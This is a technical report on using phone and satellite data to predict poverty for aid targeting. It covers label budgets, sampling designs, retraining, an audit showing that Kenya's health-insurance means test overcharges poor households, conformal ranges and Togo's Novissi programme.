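Aiken and colleagues tested their models on a fifth of the people and trained them on between 10 and 5,000 of the rest. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 1,000 to 2,000 people and was still rising slowly at 4,500. They conclude that about 1,000 people are enough for a reasonably accurate model.

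That is a modest standard, since even Togo's full-sample correlation of 0.59 means the predictions account for only about 35% of the variation in assets (0.59²). The figure of 1,000 also depends on Togo and Malawi, because the other two surveys were smaller than 1,000. In Afghanistan the test group had only about 106 people, so the true correlation could easily be anywhere from zero to 0.4.

The number of labels matters less than the choice of outcome. Aiken and colleagues found that phone data predict lasting poverty much better than passing hardship:

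| Outcome | Correlation, worst to best country |
|---|---|
| Asset index | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Poverty in money, education and basic services combined | 0.29 to 0.57 |
| Consumption | 0.04 to 0.54 |
| Mental health | 0.01 to 0.23 |
| Food security | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| Monthly income | −0.01 to 0.03 |

The likely reason is that one to three months of phone records mostly reflect settled habits. A family that owns a fridge in October will probably still own it in December, but running out of food for a week may not change the calls they make. Income in a single month is also a noisy measure, especially for a farmer who sells one harvest a year. An agency that wants to find hungry households after a drought may therefore get a poor model no matter how many people it surveys.

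The study has only one survey wave per country, so it can't show whether a model would detect that a household had become poorer. It also covers only people with phones.

An operator that adapts an existing model may need far fewer labels. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* describes a model trained on Malawi's 2008 census and then adapted with 144 labels from a 2016 survey. It was about as accurate as rival models that used the whole survey, which had ten times as many labels. Each label was an average for a small area, so 144 labels required many more than 144 interviews. The old census was useful for training, but old figures can be a very poor substitute for new ones. In Mozambique, wealth in the earlier census predicted wealth a decade later with an R-squared of −0.71, worse than assuming that every place has average wealth.

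The budget also has to pay for test labels. With 200 test households, a correlation of 0.4 has a margin of error of about 0.12. An operator that wants separate urban and rural results needs 200 test households in each group, so a project with 1,000 training labels has to survey about 1,400 households. This can be affordable. *Transfer Learning for Socioeconomic Estimation in Forced-Displacement Settings* (Ndung'u, Daoud and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier phone-data project whose survey cost about $12,000 and took four weeks.

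### Where to collect them

There are four common sampling designs:

| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | Every household has the same chance of selection | High travel costs; few labels from small groups |
| Stratified | The surveyor draws a set number at random from each group, such as urban and rural | Requires knowing each household's group in advance |
| Clustered | The surveyor picks villages at random and interviews several households in each | Neighbours are alike, so each extra interview adds less |
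| Uncertainty-based | The surveyor trains a model on the first labels, then looks for people it is least sure about | Requires several rounds of fieldwork |

Surveyors often combine stratified and clustered sampling. To see what clustering costs, let m be the number of interviews per village and ρ the correlation between households in the same village. For estimating an average, n clustered interviews are worth about

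n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Suppose it costs $100 to reach a village and $10 to interview each household there, ρ is 0.3 and the budget is $20,000.

| Interviews per village | Villages | Total interviews | Worth in independent interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | 181 | 181 |
| 5 | 133 | 665 | 302 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 270 |
| 20 | 66 | 1,320 | 197 |

Twenty interviews per village give the biggest dataset but only slightly more information than one interview in each of 181 villages. These figures are for estimating an average, so they are only a rough guide to training a model.

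*Mapping on a Budget* (Betti, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) tested the same trade-off for satellite models. It started with a clustered sample from a few regions, as a government survey might provide, and simulated spending extra money on more labels. Labels from regions outside the first sample cost more, because surveyors had to travel there and train new staff.

Their own method scores a planned sample by how evenly it covers different groups of places:

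score = −½ × Σ (γ ÷ √n_g) − ½ × (1 ÷ √n)

Here n_g is the number of labels from group g, γ is that group's share of the population, n is the total number of labels, and a score closer to zero is better. Because of the square roots, an added label improves the score more when it comes from a group with few labels. Suppose one region has 400 labels and an equally populous remote region has 25. Adding 75 labels to the first region lowers its 1 ÷ √n_g from 0.050 to 0.046. If remote labels cost twice as much, the same money buys 37 of them, which lowers the remote region's value from 0.20 to 0.13.

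The table shows R-squared on places across the whole country, at the largest budget for which Betti and colleagues could compare every method:

| Use of the extra budget | Household consumption, India | Soil, Togo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| More clusters in the regions already sampled | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| As many cheap labels as possible | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Random clusters anywhere, ignoring cost | 0.29 | 0.20 |
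| Balanced across administrative regions | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Balanced across places that look alike from above | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Spreading the labels out helped far more than collecting extra cheap ones. The balanced designs only slightly outperformed random clusters, often within the margin of error, and random clusters did best at half the Indian budget (0.26 against 0.19 and 0.18). The Indian result is more relevant here because the Togolese data measured soil rather than poverty.

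Uncertainty-based sampling seems to be no better than random sampling for collecting retraining data. In *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?*, Soman, Aiken and colleagues (2022) asked whether Togo's emergency aid programme could have trained a better phone-based model with the same number of interviews. From a survey of 4,595 households, they set aside 1,149 for testing and gave the model the others' consumption figures in batches.

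One sampling strategy favoured people on whom different parts of the model disagreed. Another favoured people with close to a 50% chance of living on less than $1.90 a day, and others favoured regions where the model performed badly. After 50 simulations of each, none was substantially more accurate than uniform random sampling, and none noticeably reduced the differences between regions. The first strategy raised the share of selected people who were actually poor by about 1%, but it missed more poor people.

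Soman and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps the model's predictions are uncertain for people whose phone use reveals little about their consumption, in which case interviewing more of them won't help. The researchers also assumed that every interview costs the same, which is realistic for a phone survey but not for visits to remote villages.

The two studies are compatible. Random sampling in Togo already covered the whole country, so a cleverer design could add little. In India the original sample had missed most of the country, so almost any design that reached the rest was an improvement. A sensible default is therefore a random sample of villages within each region, with urban and rural places sampled separately and a few households in each village. If the operator knows which markets rely on cash, it should include enough of those too.

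### Correcting the level before retraining

The operator should first test the existing model against the new labels and compare its R-squared with the squared correlation, r², between predictions and labels. R-squared falls if the predictions are all too high or too bunched together. Such errors don't affect r², which is the highest R-squared that any straight-line rescaling of the predictions could achieve on those labels.

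If the squared correlation (r²) is high but the coefficient of determination (R-squared) is low, the model ranks places well but its estimates are too high or too low overall. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* reports this pattern for African countries left out of training, where r² stayed above 0.65. A small random sample of local labels is enough to correct the overall error. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 6 points, 36 labels will estimate the average error to within about 2 points.

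If both numbers are low, rescaling won't help much, as Ndung'u and colleagues showed. They took a satellite model trained on surveys of about 1.2 million households in 36 African countries and applied it to areas of South Sudan, Cameroon and Zambia where refugees and other displaced people live. The model predicted living standards on an index from 0 to 100. Each label was the average index value for a square about 6.7 km across with at least five surveyed households.

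| Country | Labelled squares | R-squared, applied directly | r², applied directly | R-squared after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | 211 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.62 or 0.26 |
| Cameroon | 238 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.28 or 0.43 |
| Zambia | 159 | −0.49 | 0.04 | 0.44 or 0.41 |

Even perfect rescaling would have given the model an R-squared of at most 0.17. Fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on local data, raised the R-squared to 0.40 for the three countries together.

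The results for single countries are much less certain. The paper's main text and appendix give different figures, both shown in the table, with no explanation. The results may be unstable partly because Ndung'u and colleagues divided each country into four groups of regions and tested on one at a time, so a South Sudanese test group would have had only about 50 distinct squares.

The 608 labels were also expensive to collect, because they came from surveys of nearly 18,000 households. Ndung'u and colleagues increased the number of squares to 1,123 by shifting the frame around crowded settlements, but the overlapping squares contain mostly the same households.

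It is also unclear how much the original 36-country training contributed, because the fine-tuned model had data on buildings that the original lacked, and Ndung'u and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on the local labels alone. An operator should run that comparison, which takes little extra work, since a simple local model may do just as well.

### Choosing how to retrain

| Approach | When it suits | Main risk |
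|---|---|---|
| Local model, trained only on local labels | 1,000 or more labels, and other places work differently | Learns chance patterns if labels are few |
| Pooled model, trained on all places together | Inputs mean much the same everywhere | Fits the places with most data |
| Separate urban and rural models | Plenty of labels from each, both poor and better off | Each model has less data |
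| Fine-tuning | A good existing model and a few hundred labels | Learns chance patterns, or gets worse in old places |
| Partial pooling | Many districts with few labels each | Understates how unusual a district is |

A pooled model can match a local one if its training data include the place in question. In tests across 34 African countries, *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* reports an R-squared of 0.63 for a pooled model and 0.64 for models trained on one country at a time. Pooling lowered performance only slightly on average, and one model is easier to maintain than 34.

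An operator fine-tuning a model has to choose how much of it to change. Retraining all of it on a small survey risks overfitting, or learning chance patterns that don't hold for other households. Ndung'u and colleagues froze the early layers, which detect general features of an image, and retrained the rest. The Malawi model kept its original numbers fixed and learned a small set of corrections to them. This worked better than retraining only the last layer, whatever share of the survey was available.

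Separate urban and rural models are an obvious choice when the same input means different things in the two places. Colombia has split the formula it uses to score households for social programmes into more models with each new version. According to *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, a World Bank book, the first version used one national model and the second had separate urban and rural models. The third had one model for 14 cities, one for other urban areas and one for rural areas, and the fourth has many models, also divided by department. The book doesn't report how much each change improved accuracy.

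Some places have too few examples to split between separate models. For example, an urban-only model trained on the Sri Lankan data that Algama and colleagues used would have had no poor places to learn from.

The four-country phone study scored each model on its own kind of sample, so its results don't show whether a single national model works better than separate urban and rural ones. In Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, national models had correlations of 0.44 to 0.60, compared with 0.33 to 0.51 for urban models and 0.32 to 0.37 for rural ones. But the national figures partly reflect the models' ability to distinguish urban from rural areas. A fair comparison would score the national and rural models on the same rural people.

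A simpler alternative is to keep one model and add one fixed amount to all urban predictions and another to all rural ones, so that each group's average is right. In their earlier study of satellite maps in ten countries, Aiken and colleagues found that this adjustment often brought the division of aid between urban and rural areas closer to what it should have been. In the Philippines and the United States, where using the maps already gave rural areas too much aid, it could make the division worse. The adjustment also has the same limits as separate cut-offs.

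### Partial pooling for districts with few labels

Suppose a pooled model overestimates wealth by 2 points on average across all districts. In one district, the nine surveyed households are on average 10 points poorer than it predicted. Subtracting 10 points from every prediction there would put a lot of trust in nine households, but subtracting 2 would ignore them. Partial pooling uses a weighted average:

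correction = w × local error + (1 − w) × overall error

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ² ÷ n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the model's true average error between districts, σ is the standard deviation of its errors between households within a district, and n is the number of households surveyed there. If τ is 5 and σ is 15:

- With 9 households, w = 25 ÷ (25 + 225 ÷ 9) = 0.5, and the correction is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 points.
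- With 81 households and the same local error, w = 25 ÷ (25 + 225 ÷ 81) = 0.9, and the correction is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 points.

A district with no labels has a w of zero and gets the overall correction of 2 points.

Partial pooling helps most when the local estimate is noisy and the district is fairly typical. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) gives the exact condition. In this example, with nine households, partial pooling has a lower expected squared error than the local average unless the district's true error is more than about 8.7 points from the overall error. A mining town or a refugee camp could differ by that much. The operator can pool such a place with others like it, or survey enough households there to rely on the local figure.

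Partial pooling can be only slightly more accurate than a single pooled model. *Active learning for regression in engineering populations* (2024) compared these two approaches and separate models on seven machine tools, some with very little data. The total squared error was 0.234 with separate models, 0.187 with one model for all the tools and 0.176 with partial pooling.

### Signs that retraining has gone wrong

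The most serious warning sign is a gain that appears only in places that are easy to reach. This could happen if 80% of the new labels, for both training and testing, come from villages near a main road, although half the population lives far from one.

| | Typical error before | Typical error after |
|---|---|---|
| Near the road | 10 | 7 |
| Far from the road | 12 | 13 |
| Average in the test data (80:20) | 10.4 | 8.2 |
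| Average in the population (50:50) | 11 | 10 |

Retraining cut the true error by less than a tenth, although the test average suggests a cut of about a fifth. It also made the model worse for half the population. The operator should report results by distance from a road or town as well as by urban and rural area, and should pay for enough test labels from remote places to do so.

Another sign is overfitting, where the error keeps falling on the training labels but not on the test labels. The operator should also keep a test set from the places the model already served, since fine-tuning for a new district can make predictions worse in the old ones.

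A model's predictions can be too close together even when their average is correct, which makes the problem easy to miss. The fine-tuned model for displaced people still overestimated living standards in the poorest places and underestimated them in the better-off ones. Evaluators can detect this by comparing the spread of predictions before and after retraining and checking the average error among the poorest fifth of test households.

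Aid itself can distort a retrained model. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* points out that families may spend the money on repairing their house or buying an asset, both of which a proxy means test counts. Their scores then improve, and they may lose the aid. Before using a new formula, the agency should check how many current recipients would lose their place and interview some of them about what they can afford without the payments.

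Retraining may improve accuracy too little to be worth the disruption, since a new formula changes everyone's score and takes benefits away from some people. In 2011, the Palestinian Authority tested its formula against newer survey data and decided the gain in accuracy was too small to justify a change. Instead, it worked on improving how it delivered aid.

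## Setting charges and cut-offs from uncertain predictions

A retrained model still makes errors, and they do the most direct harm when an operator sets a charge from each prediction. Kenya's Social Health Authority, for example, estimates the household incomes of informal workers nationwide and charges each household a share of the estimate for health insurance, so it overcharges families whose income it overestimates.

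### How Kenya sets premiums

The authority replaced an older insurance fund in October 2024. Salaried workers pay 2.75% of their gross pay, which employers deduct. But 83% of the workforce is informal and has no reliable income records, according to Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026). Under Kenya Gazette's *The Social Health Insurance Regulations, 2024* (2024), households without a salary also pay 2.75% of their income, which the authority estimates with a means test, with a minimum of 300 shillings (about $2.30) a month. The authority uses the same test to find households that can't pay, whose premiums the government must cover.

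In simplified form, the formula in the regulations is

log(income per person) = a + b · X + c · Z + error

X is a list of facts about the household, such as its roof and water source, and Z is a list of facts about its members. The weights a, b and c differ between urban and rural households. Because the formula predicts a logarithm, an error of a given size makes the estimate wrong by the same percentage, say 50% too high, for rich and poor families alike.

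Africa Uncensored describes a hypothetical farming family in rural Murang'a County after a bad harvest. The family earns 11,000 shillings a month, but the formula estimates 18,500. Their phone, radio and electricity raise the estimate, and none of the questions cover the harvest. They should pay 303 shillings but would pay 509.

Some of the burden on poor families comes from the law, not the model. The 300-shilling minimum is 2.75% of an income of about 10,900 shillings, so a household that earns 5,000 pays 6% of its income even if the authority estimates that income perfectly.

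### What the audit found

Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) describes an audit that Lighthouse, an investigative newsroom, carried out with Africa Uncensored and The Guardian. The authority disclosed the formula and its 43 inputs only after Kenya's Ombudsman ordered it to respond. It withheld the weights, so the reporters estimated them from the 2021 household survey that the authority had used to train its model. The survey records the consumption of about 17,000 households. The reporters fitted separate urban and rural models to 80% of the households and tested them on the other 20%.

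Lighthouse Reports published these results:

| Households | Result |
|---|---|
| Urban | R-squared of 0.66 |
| Rural | R-squared of 0.46 |
| Poorest group | 80% overestimated, 16% about right |
| Richest group | More than 60% underestimated |
| Poorest 40% | 39% estimated to be above that group (the exclusion error) |
| Poorest 25% | More than half estimated to be above that group |

An elderly farmer and his wife in the survey sometimes skip meals. The model overestimates their income partly because they have a covered toilet, a radio and a year of vocational training. A charge based on that estimate would be more than 2.5 times what they should pay.

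### Why the model overcharges the poorest

The reporters trained and tested their model on households from the same survey, so distribution shift did not cause the overcharging they measured. It would happen even if nothing in Kenya had changed since 2021.

The cause is shrinkage toward the mean. Let y be the logarithm of a household's true consumption and ŷ the model's prediction of it. Ordinary regression chooses weights that leave the errors, y − ŷ, uncorrelated with the predictions. The covariance of ŷ and y therefore equals the variance of ŷ. If we now draw the best straight line for the average prediction at each level of true consumption, its slope is

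Cov(ŷ, y) ÷ Var(y) = Var(ŷ) ÷ Var(y) = R²

which gives

average prediction = mean + R² × (true value − mean)

This is exact if y and ŷ together follow a bell curve, and otherwise an approximation. For a rural household 1.5 standard deviations below the rural mean, the average prediction is only 0.46 × 1.5 = 0.69 standard deviations below it. For an urban household equally far below the urban mean, the average prediction is 0.99 standard deviations below. If the standard deviation of log consumption is 0.6 (an invented but plausible figure), the rural household's estimate is typically 63% too high and the urban household's 36% too high.

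Shrinkage is enough to explain the audit's results. Assuming a normal distribution, an R-squared of 0.46 implies an exclusion error of about 37% for the poorest 40% of households, and the reporters found 39%. For the poorest quarter, it implies an error of about 57%, and the reporters found more than half.

The model can still be right on average for households that receive the same estimate. If 100 families have the same roof, radio and schooling, they all get the same estimate, near the middle of the group. Families who have lost a harvest then pay too much, and those with a profitable sideline pay too little. An official who groups households by estimated income and compares their estimates with their true consumption will therefore find no bias, while a reporter who groups them by true income will find a large one.

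Stretching the predictions away from the mean would remove the average bias against the poor but make individual bills less accurate. Dividing each rural prediction's distance from the mean by 0.46 would raise the average squared error from 0.54 to 1.17 times the variance of log consumption. That is worse than giving every rural household the same average estimate, which would produce an error equal to the variance. To reduce both the bias and the error, the authority needs inputs that predict consumption better.

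Lighthouse found that the model was more likely to miss poor households if they had electricity, lived in a better-off county, had mostly female members or were headed by someone who had finished secondary school. Households with these traits are less often poor, so the model gives higher estimates even to those that are.

### What could be shift

Distribution shift may add to these errors or offset some of them. Just before the launch, IDinsight, a consultancy the authority had hired, called the system "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". It warned that the survey had too many middle-income households and very few from the poorest areas, and that several economic shocks had made the survey out of date. The audit can't test either warning, because its test households came from that survey.

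| Possible shift | Likely effect on premiums | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Families with the same belongings now consume less (concept shift) | Too high | Consumption of a new sample of households, with the same 43 questions |
| Prices have risen, so the same consumption costs more shillings (concept shift) | Too low | The same survey, with local prices |
| People fill in an online form themselves, where surveyors once asked the questions | Could go either way | A surveyor's answers for a sample of recent applicants |
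| The survey contains few households from very poor areas (covariate shift) | Unknown | Extra interviews in those areas |

Changes in prices and living standards can push the error in opposite directions. If a family consumes 10% less than in 2021 but prices are 20% higher, its spending in shillings is 8% higher (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). A formula still based on 2021 shillings would underestimate that spending, even though the family is poorer.

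One survey of recently assessed households could separate most of these effects. A surveyor would measure each household's consumption and ask the 43 questions again. The authority would then run its model twice, once on the surveyor's answers and once on the answers in the original form. Suppose estimates for poor rural households were 60% too high in the 2021 test, and are now 75% too high with the surveyor's answers and 65% too high with the form's. Changes since 2021 would have added 15 percentage points to the error and the form's answers would have removed 10, so shift would have raised the error by five points overall.

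IDinsight also proposed a replacement model that would first sort households into low, middle and high incomes, then place each one in a narrower band. Fixed rules would override some results. One would put every household with a retired head in the band from 5,000 to 10,000 shillings. According to Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues, the consultants reported that their changes improved predictions for low-income households by 7%. But they couldn't give accuracy figures without current national data, and they didn't guarantee an improvement at launch.

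Lighthouse also rebuilt this version and found that it placed 47% of low-income households in the right band, compared with 54% for the original formula. This is good evidence that the replacement doesn't fix the problem in the 2021 data, but weaker evidence about current households. The consultants had carried out a newer survey of their own, and changes that suit households in 2024 could easily lower accuracy on families interviewed in 2021. The authority told the reporters in November 2025 that it was still using the original formula.

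### The authority's reply

The authority replied in May 2026 that its tool protects poor households. *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (Nyambura, 2026) reports that 45% of the informal households assessed owe 300–500 shillings a month and 47% owe 501–850, so 92% owe 850 or less. Another 7.1% owe 1,001–3,499 shillings, and 0.4% owe more than 3,500.

This shows that very high bills are rare, but not that the bills are correct. A premium of 850 shillings implies an income of about 30,900. If the Murang'a family received that bill, they would pay 2.8 times what they should and still be among the 92%. Shrinkage also bunches estimates together, so most households would probably fall into a few neighbouring bands whether or not the poorest were paying too much.

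Some poor families would get large bills even if the model were perfect. Kenya's poverty line is set per person, and in 2021 it was 7,193 shillings a month in urban areas. A family of four living exactly on that line would still owe 791 shillings.

Nairobi Leo reports that the authority also argues the old fund was worse for the poor, because its flat fee of 500 shillings took 5% of a household's informal income of 10,000 shillings. If its income is estimated correctly, that household now pays the 300-shilling minimum, or 3%. But households with an estimated income above about 18,200 shillings pay more than the old fee, and by the authority's figures they are over half of those it has assessed.

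A stronger part of the authority's reply is that it groups households into bands and charges the lowest rate in each. The audit didn't include this adjustment, so actual overcharging may be smaller than the reporters measured, by an amount that depends on the width of the bands. A community health worker in Nairobi told Africa Uncensored that most people she registers receive a bill of 650 shillings. If 650 is the lowest rate in a band, the bands must be narrower than 501–850, which makes the discount smaller. Charging the lowest rate in a band also can't fully correct the bill of a family that belongs in a lower band.

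The authority says that households can appeal and that it is making appeals simpler and faster. Lighthouse describes a pregnant woman whose appeal the automated system denied without giving a reason. One case doesn't show how well the process works; for that, an auditor would need to know how many overcharged households appeal, how many succeed and how long they wait.

Many households don't pay at all. In March 2026, the authority had 12.6 million main members from the informal sector but 4.78 million active contributors, including salaried workers, according to Africa Check's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026). At least 62% of the informal members were therefore not paying. Overcharging may be one reason. Another may be that the regulations require a whole year's contribution at once, which is hard for a casual labourer even when the amount is right.

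The audit is limited because the reporters didn't have the authority's weights and may have missed steps such as data cleaning. They used answers given to surveyors, whereas the authority uses online forms and says it takes some values from government databases. Some families also appear among the poorest because the survey missed part of what they consumed, which makes the overcharging look worse than it is.

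These limits make the exact percentages uncertain, but the general pattern still holds. The reporters' R-squared values are close to those in an academic paper on the same survey, and any ordinary regression with R-squared values that low will predict values that are too high for the poorest. Academics at three universities also reviewed the reconstruction.

### Putting a range around each estimate

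Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a range around each new prediction. The range gives the authority a rough idea of how wrong a family's estimate might be, which it can't get from an R-squared.

Suppose the authority measures the consumption of a calibration set, 99 households that it didn't use for training. It works out how many times too high or too low each estimate was, sorts the 99 errors by size and takes the 90th smallest. If a new household comes from the same population, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the others, so there is a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th. If the 90th error is a factor of 2, the range for an estimate of 18,500 shillings is 9,250 to 37,000.

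The 90% is called the coverage, and the method achieves it without assuming that the model is good or that errors follow a bell curve. A bad model gets wide ranges. But coverage is an average over many possible calibration sets. With a single set, the true figure will usually be between 84% and 95% for 99 households, and between 88% and 92% for 1,000.

The guarantee fails when new households come from a different population, for example when an operator sets a range on urban data and uses it in villages. If we use the Kenyan R-squared values and again assume a standard deviation of 0.6 in both places, 90% of urban estimates are within a factor of 1.8 of the true value, and 90% of rural estimates are within a factor of 2.1. If the authority used the urban factor for rural households, its "90%" ranges would contain the true value only 81% of the time.

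A test on real data found a bigger drop in coverage. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, from January 2026, used PovertyMap data from 2014–2016, treated urban and rural places as two populations, and aimed for 90% coverage. When ranges set on one population were applied to the other, coverage was as low as about 60%. Wealth is distributed very differently in the two settings, so past errors in one were a poor guide to errors in the other.

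The simplest solution is to calibrate each group separately. An insurer that knows a household is rural can set its range using prediction errors from rural households. A lender that has only a phone number can calculate an urban range and a rural range and keep every value that falls in either. This gives at least 90% coverage for any mix of the two groups, but the combined ranges are often much wider than necessary. The January paper's method learns a shared way of scoring possible values that focuses on whichever group is harder to cover. On PovertyMap, it kept coverage close to 90% in the worse-covered group, with narrower ranges than combining the two.

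Even when each group is calibrated separately, coverage is too low for the poorest people within it. With the rural factor of 2.1, coverage across all rural households is 90%. But shrinkage makes errors larger for the poorest, so coverage falls to about 79% for households 1.5 standard deviations below the mean and 60% for those two standard deviations below. An operator can't give these households the right range because it doesn't know which households they are.

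### Calibrating a decision

Pettersson and colleagues address this problem in their August 2026 work on satellite maps. They first calculated ordinary conformal ranges for their model's predictions. Despite the model's high R-squared, the median 90% range was 28.7 points wide on the 100-point wealth index. A range of that width centred on the average place runs from 18.1 to 46.8, which covers everything from homes with basic floors and few durable goods to homes with televisions and fridges. About 40% of the surveyed places fall within this range.

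Many programmes only need to decide whether a place is above or below a line, not estimate a full range. Pettersson and colleagues so split the calibration places into those truly below the poverty line and those above it. They use the first group's errors to limit how often the method classifies a poor place as above the line, and the second group's to limit how often it classifies a better-off place as below it. If the evidence is too weak to meet both limits, the method returns "indeterminate".

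With the line at 20 points and a 5% limit each on missing poor places and including better-off ones, the method classified 69% of places. Ordinary conformal ranges classified only 34%, because they guard against errors that wouldn't change the decision. An agency can also set different limits for the two errors, such as 2% for the first and 15% for the second.

The other 31% of places need further checking. In a simulated aid programme for the poorest quarter of places in 17 countries, Pettersson and colleagues gave aid directly to places that were clearly poor, gave none to those clearly above the cut-off and surveyed the rest. On average, this delivered more aid per eligible place than giving to every place or surveying every place. However, the comparison put full surveys at a disadvantage because the total budget equalled the cost of surveying every place, which left no money for aid.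 The advantage of surveying only the uncertain places would be smaller where surveys are cheap relative to the aid.

The limits also apply to all poor places taken together, so an agency could miss 5% of them overall but far more in one region. Pettersson and colleagues recommend a small, recent calibration survey in each region where a programme operates.

### When charging the poor is the worse mistake

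A cut-off should depend on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose the Kenyan government decides that charging a household too poor to pay is four times as bad as exempting one that could have paid. If the chance that a household is poor is p, charging it causes an expected harm of 4 × p and exempting it causes 1 × (1 − p). Exempting is better whenever 4p is greater than 1 − p, which means whenever p is above 20%. In general, the government should exempt a household if

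p > harm of a wrong exemption ÷ (harm of a wrong charge + harm of a wrong exemption)

If the harms were equal, the threshold would be 50%, which means exempting households whose estimates fall below the poverty line. A 20% threshold requires a higher cut-off, by an amount that depends on the model's errors. Under the earlier assumptions, the cut-off would be 45% above the poverty line in rural areas and 34% above it in urban areas. The rural cut-off is higher because estimates for rural households are less certain.

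The table shows the effect for 1,000 rural households, of whom 400 are poor. One unit of harm is one wrong exemption.

| Rural cut-off | Poor households charged | Better-off households exempted | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the poverty line | 149 | 103 | 699 |
| 45% above it | 29 | 333 | 449 |

The higher cut-off spares 120 poor households but raises the number of exemptions from about 350 to 700, and the government has to pay the exempt households' premiums. If it can't afford them, it could send someone to check households with estimates between the two cut-offs. Kenya already has about 100,000 community health volunteers, many of whom visit families to help them register.

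The same reasoning works for a premium that rises with income. If overcharging by a shilling is four times as bad as undercharging by a shilling, the authority does best to charge on an income that the household has only a 20% chance of falling below. It can find this income by dividing its estimate by a factor, chosen so that 20% of calibration households have true incomes below their reduced estimates. Under the earlier assumptions the factor is 1.45 in rural areas, so the Murang'a family would pay 351 shillings instead of 509.

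This is a more precise version of the authority's lower-bound estimates, and an auditor could check it if the authority published the 20% figure. It would also cut rural premiums by up to 31%, including those of rich households that already pay too little. Raising the 2.75% rate to recover the money would cancel the protection for the poor.

Kenya's government made the opposite choice, according to David Khaoya, a health economist who helped develop the means test. He told Africa Uncensored that the government gave priority to assessing richer households correctly, even though this meant overcharging more poor ones. He reasoned that rich people who pay too little will never report it, whereas poor people who pay too much can appeal.

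That argument depends on how many overcharged poor households appeal and win. If a wrong charge does four times as much harm as a wrong exemption, and a successful appeal undoes all of that harm, three-quarters of these households would have to appeal and win for the two mistakes to be equally harmful on average. Favouring accuracy for the rich would require an even larger share, and the corrections would have to come before anyone in the family needed a hospital.

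## Comparing the model with simpler rules

Without a model, an aid agency might pay everyone in the poorest districts or ask villagers who needs help. Even an accurate model is worth using only if it does better than the method the agency would otherwise use on the same budget. The comparison has to count everyone who should qualify, including people with no phone, records or registration.

Suppose 1,000 people are eligible for a cash grant and 300 of them own no phone. A phone-based model tested only on phone owners finds 70% of the eligible ones, so its reported exclusion error is 30%. But it finds only 490 of the 1,000 eligible people (70% of 700), so its exclusion error among all of them is 51%. If village leaders with the same number of grants would find 550, an exclusion error of 45%, the agency should use the leaders, even though the model's reported error is lower.

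### Togo's Novissi programme

Togo's government launched Novissi in April 2020 to send cash by mobile money during the pandemic. It first paid informal workers around the capital, using the occupations on the voter roll to identify them. It then wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest cantons (the country's smallest administrative units), but had enough money for only 29% of those who registered. Togo had no registry of household incomes or assets.

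Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, trained a model on phone metadata and compared it with other ways of choosing 29% of people. They tested the rural programme on a phone survey of 8,915 people, and simulated a national programme with 4,171 households from an earlier in-person survey. The table shows the share of the poorest 29% whom each method missed:

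| Method | Rural programme | National simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers | 78% | 76% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest occupation (farm workers) | 59% | 48% |
| Phone-based model | 53% | 50% |
| Asset index, from a full registry | 70% | 46% |
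| Ten-question poverty score, from a full registry | No data | 40% |
| Proxy means test, from a full registry | No data | 37% |

In the rural programme, the model was the best method available to the government. In the national simulation, it outperformed choosing by canton by only two points, which is within the margin of error, and paying farm workers did slightly better than the model. The results probably differ because people in the 100 poorest cantons are more alike, so place and occupation are less useful for identifying the poorest people there than across the whole country.

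The registry methods were hypothetical, since the government had no time to build a registry during the pandemic. The 37% for the proxy means test is probably too low, because the researchers fitted the formula to the same survey they tested it on, and real formulas lose accuracy as they age. For the rural figures, the phone survey didn't measure consumption, so the study defined the "true" poor as those with the lowest scores on a proxy means test that explains about 48% of the variation in consumption. That score partly depends on a household's prefecture, which favours the rule that chooses by prefecture.

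The rule of paying informal workers did worse than a lottery at finding the poorest people, but the government had chosen it to help those whom the lockdown had put out of work.

### People the phone model never scored

Everyone in both Togo tests had a phone with recent activity. In the in-person survey, households that gave no phone number consumed an average of $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one. In rural areas, 71% of men but only 33% of women owned a phone. Novissi took registrations and made payments by phone, so all the government's options excluded people without one. It was therefore fair to compare those options among phone owners only, but it would not be fair to compare the phone model with an in-person registry on the same basis.

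Registration excluded more people than the model did. Of every 100 adults in the eligible cantons, about 87 were on the voter roll, 35 tried to register and 25 succeeded. Between 3% and 27% of registrations came from phone numbers with no recent activity for the model to score. The model identified 61% of the poor people who registered. If poor adults dropped out at the same rate as everyone else, the programme reached about 11 to 15 of every 100 people it should have, and a perfect model would have reached at most 25. Helping people to register might have achieved more than improving the model.

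*Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when an agency also considers people without phones for aid. It used an Afghan programme that gave "ultra-poor" households cash, training and a productive asset. Villagers had ranked their neighbours by wealth, and staff had then checked the poorest against six criteria, such as having no adult man who earned an income. The study measured how well other data could reproduce that selection.

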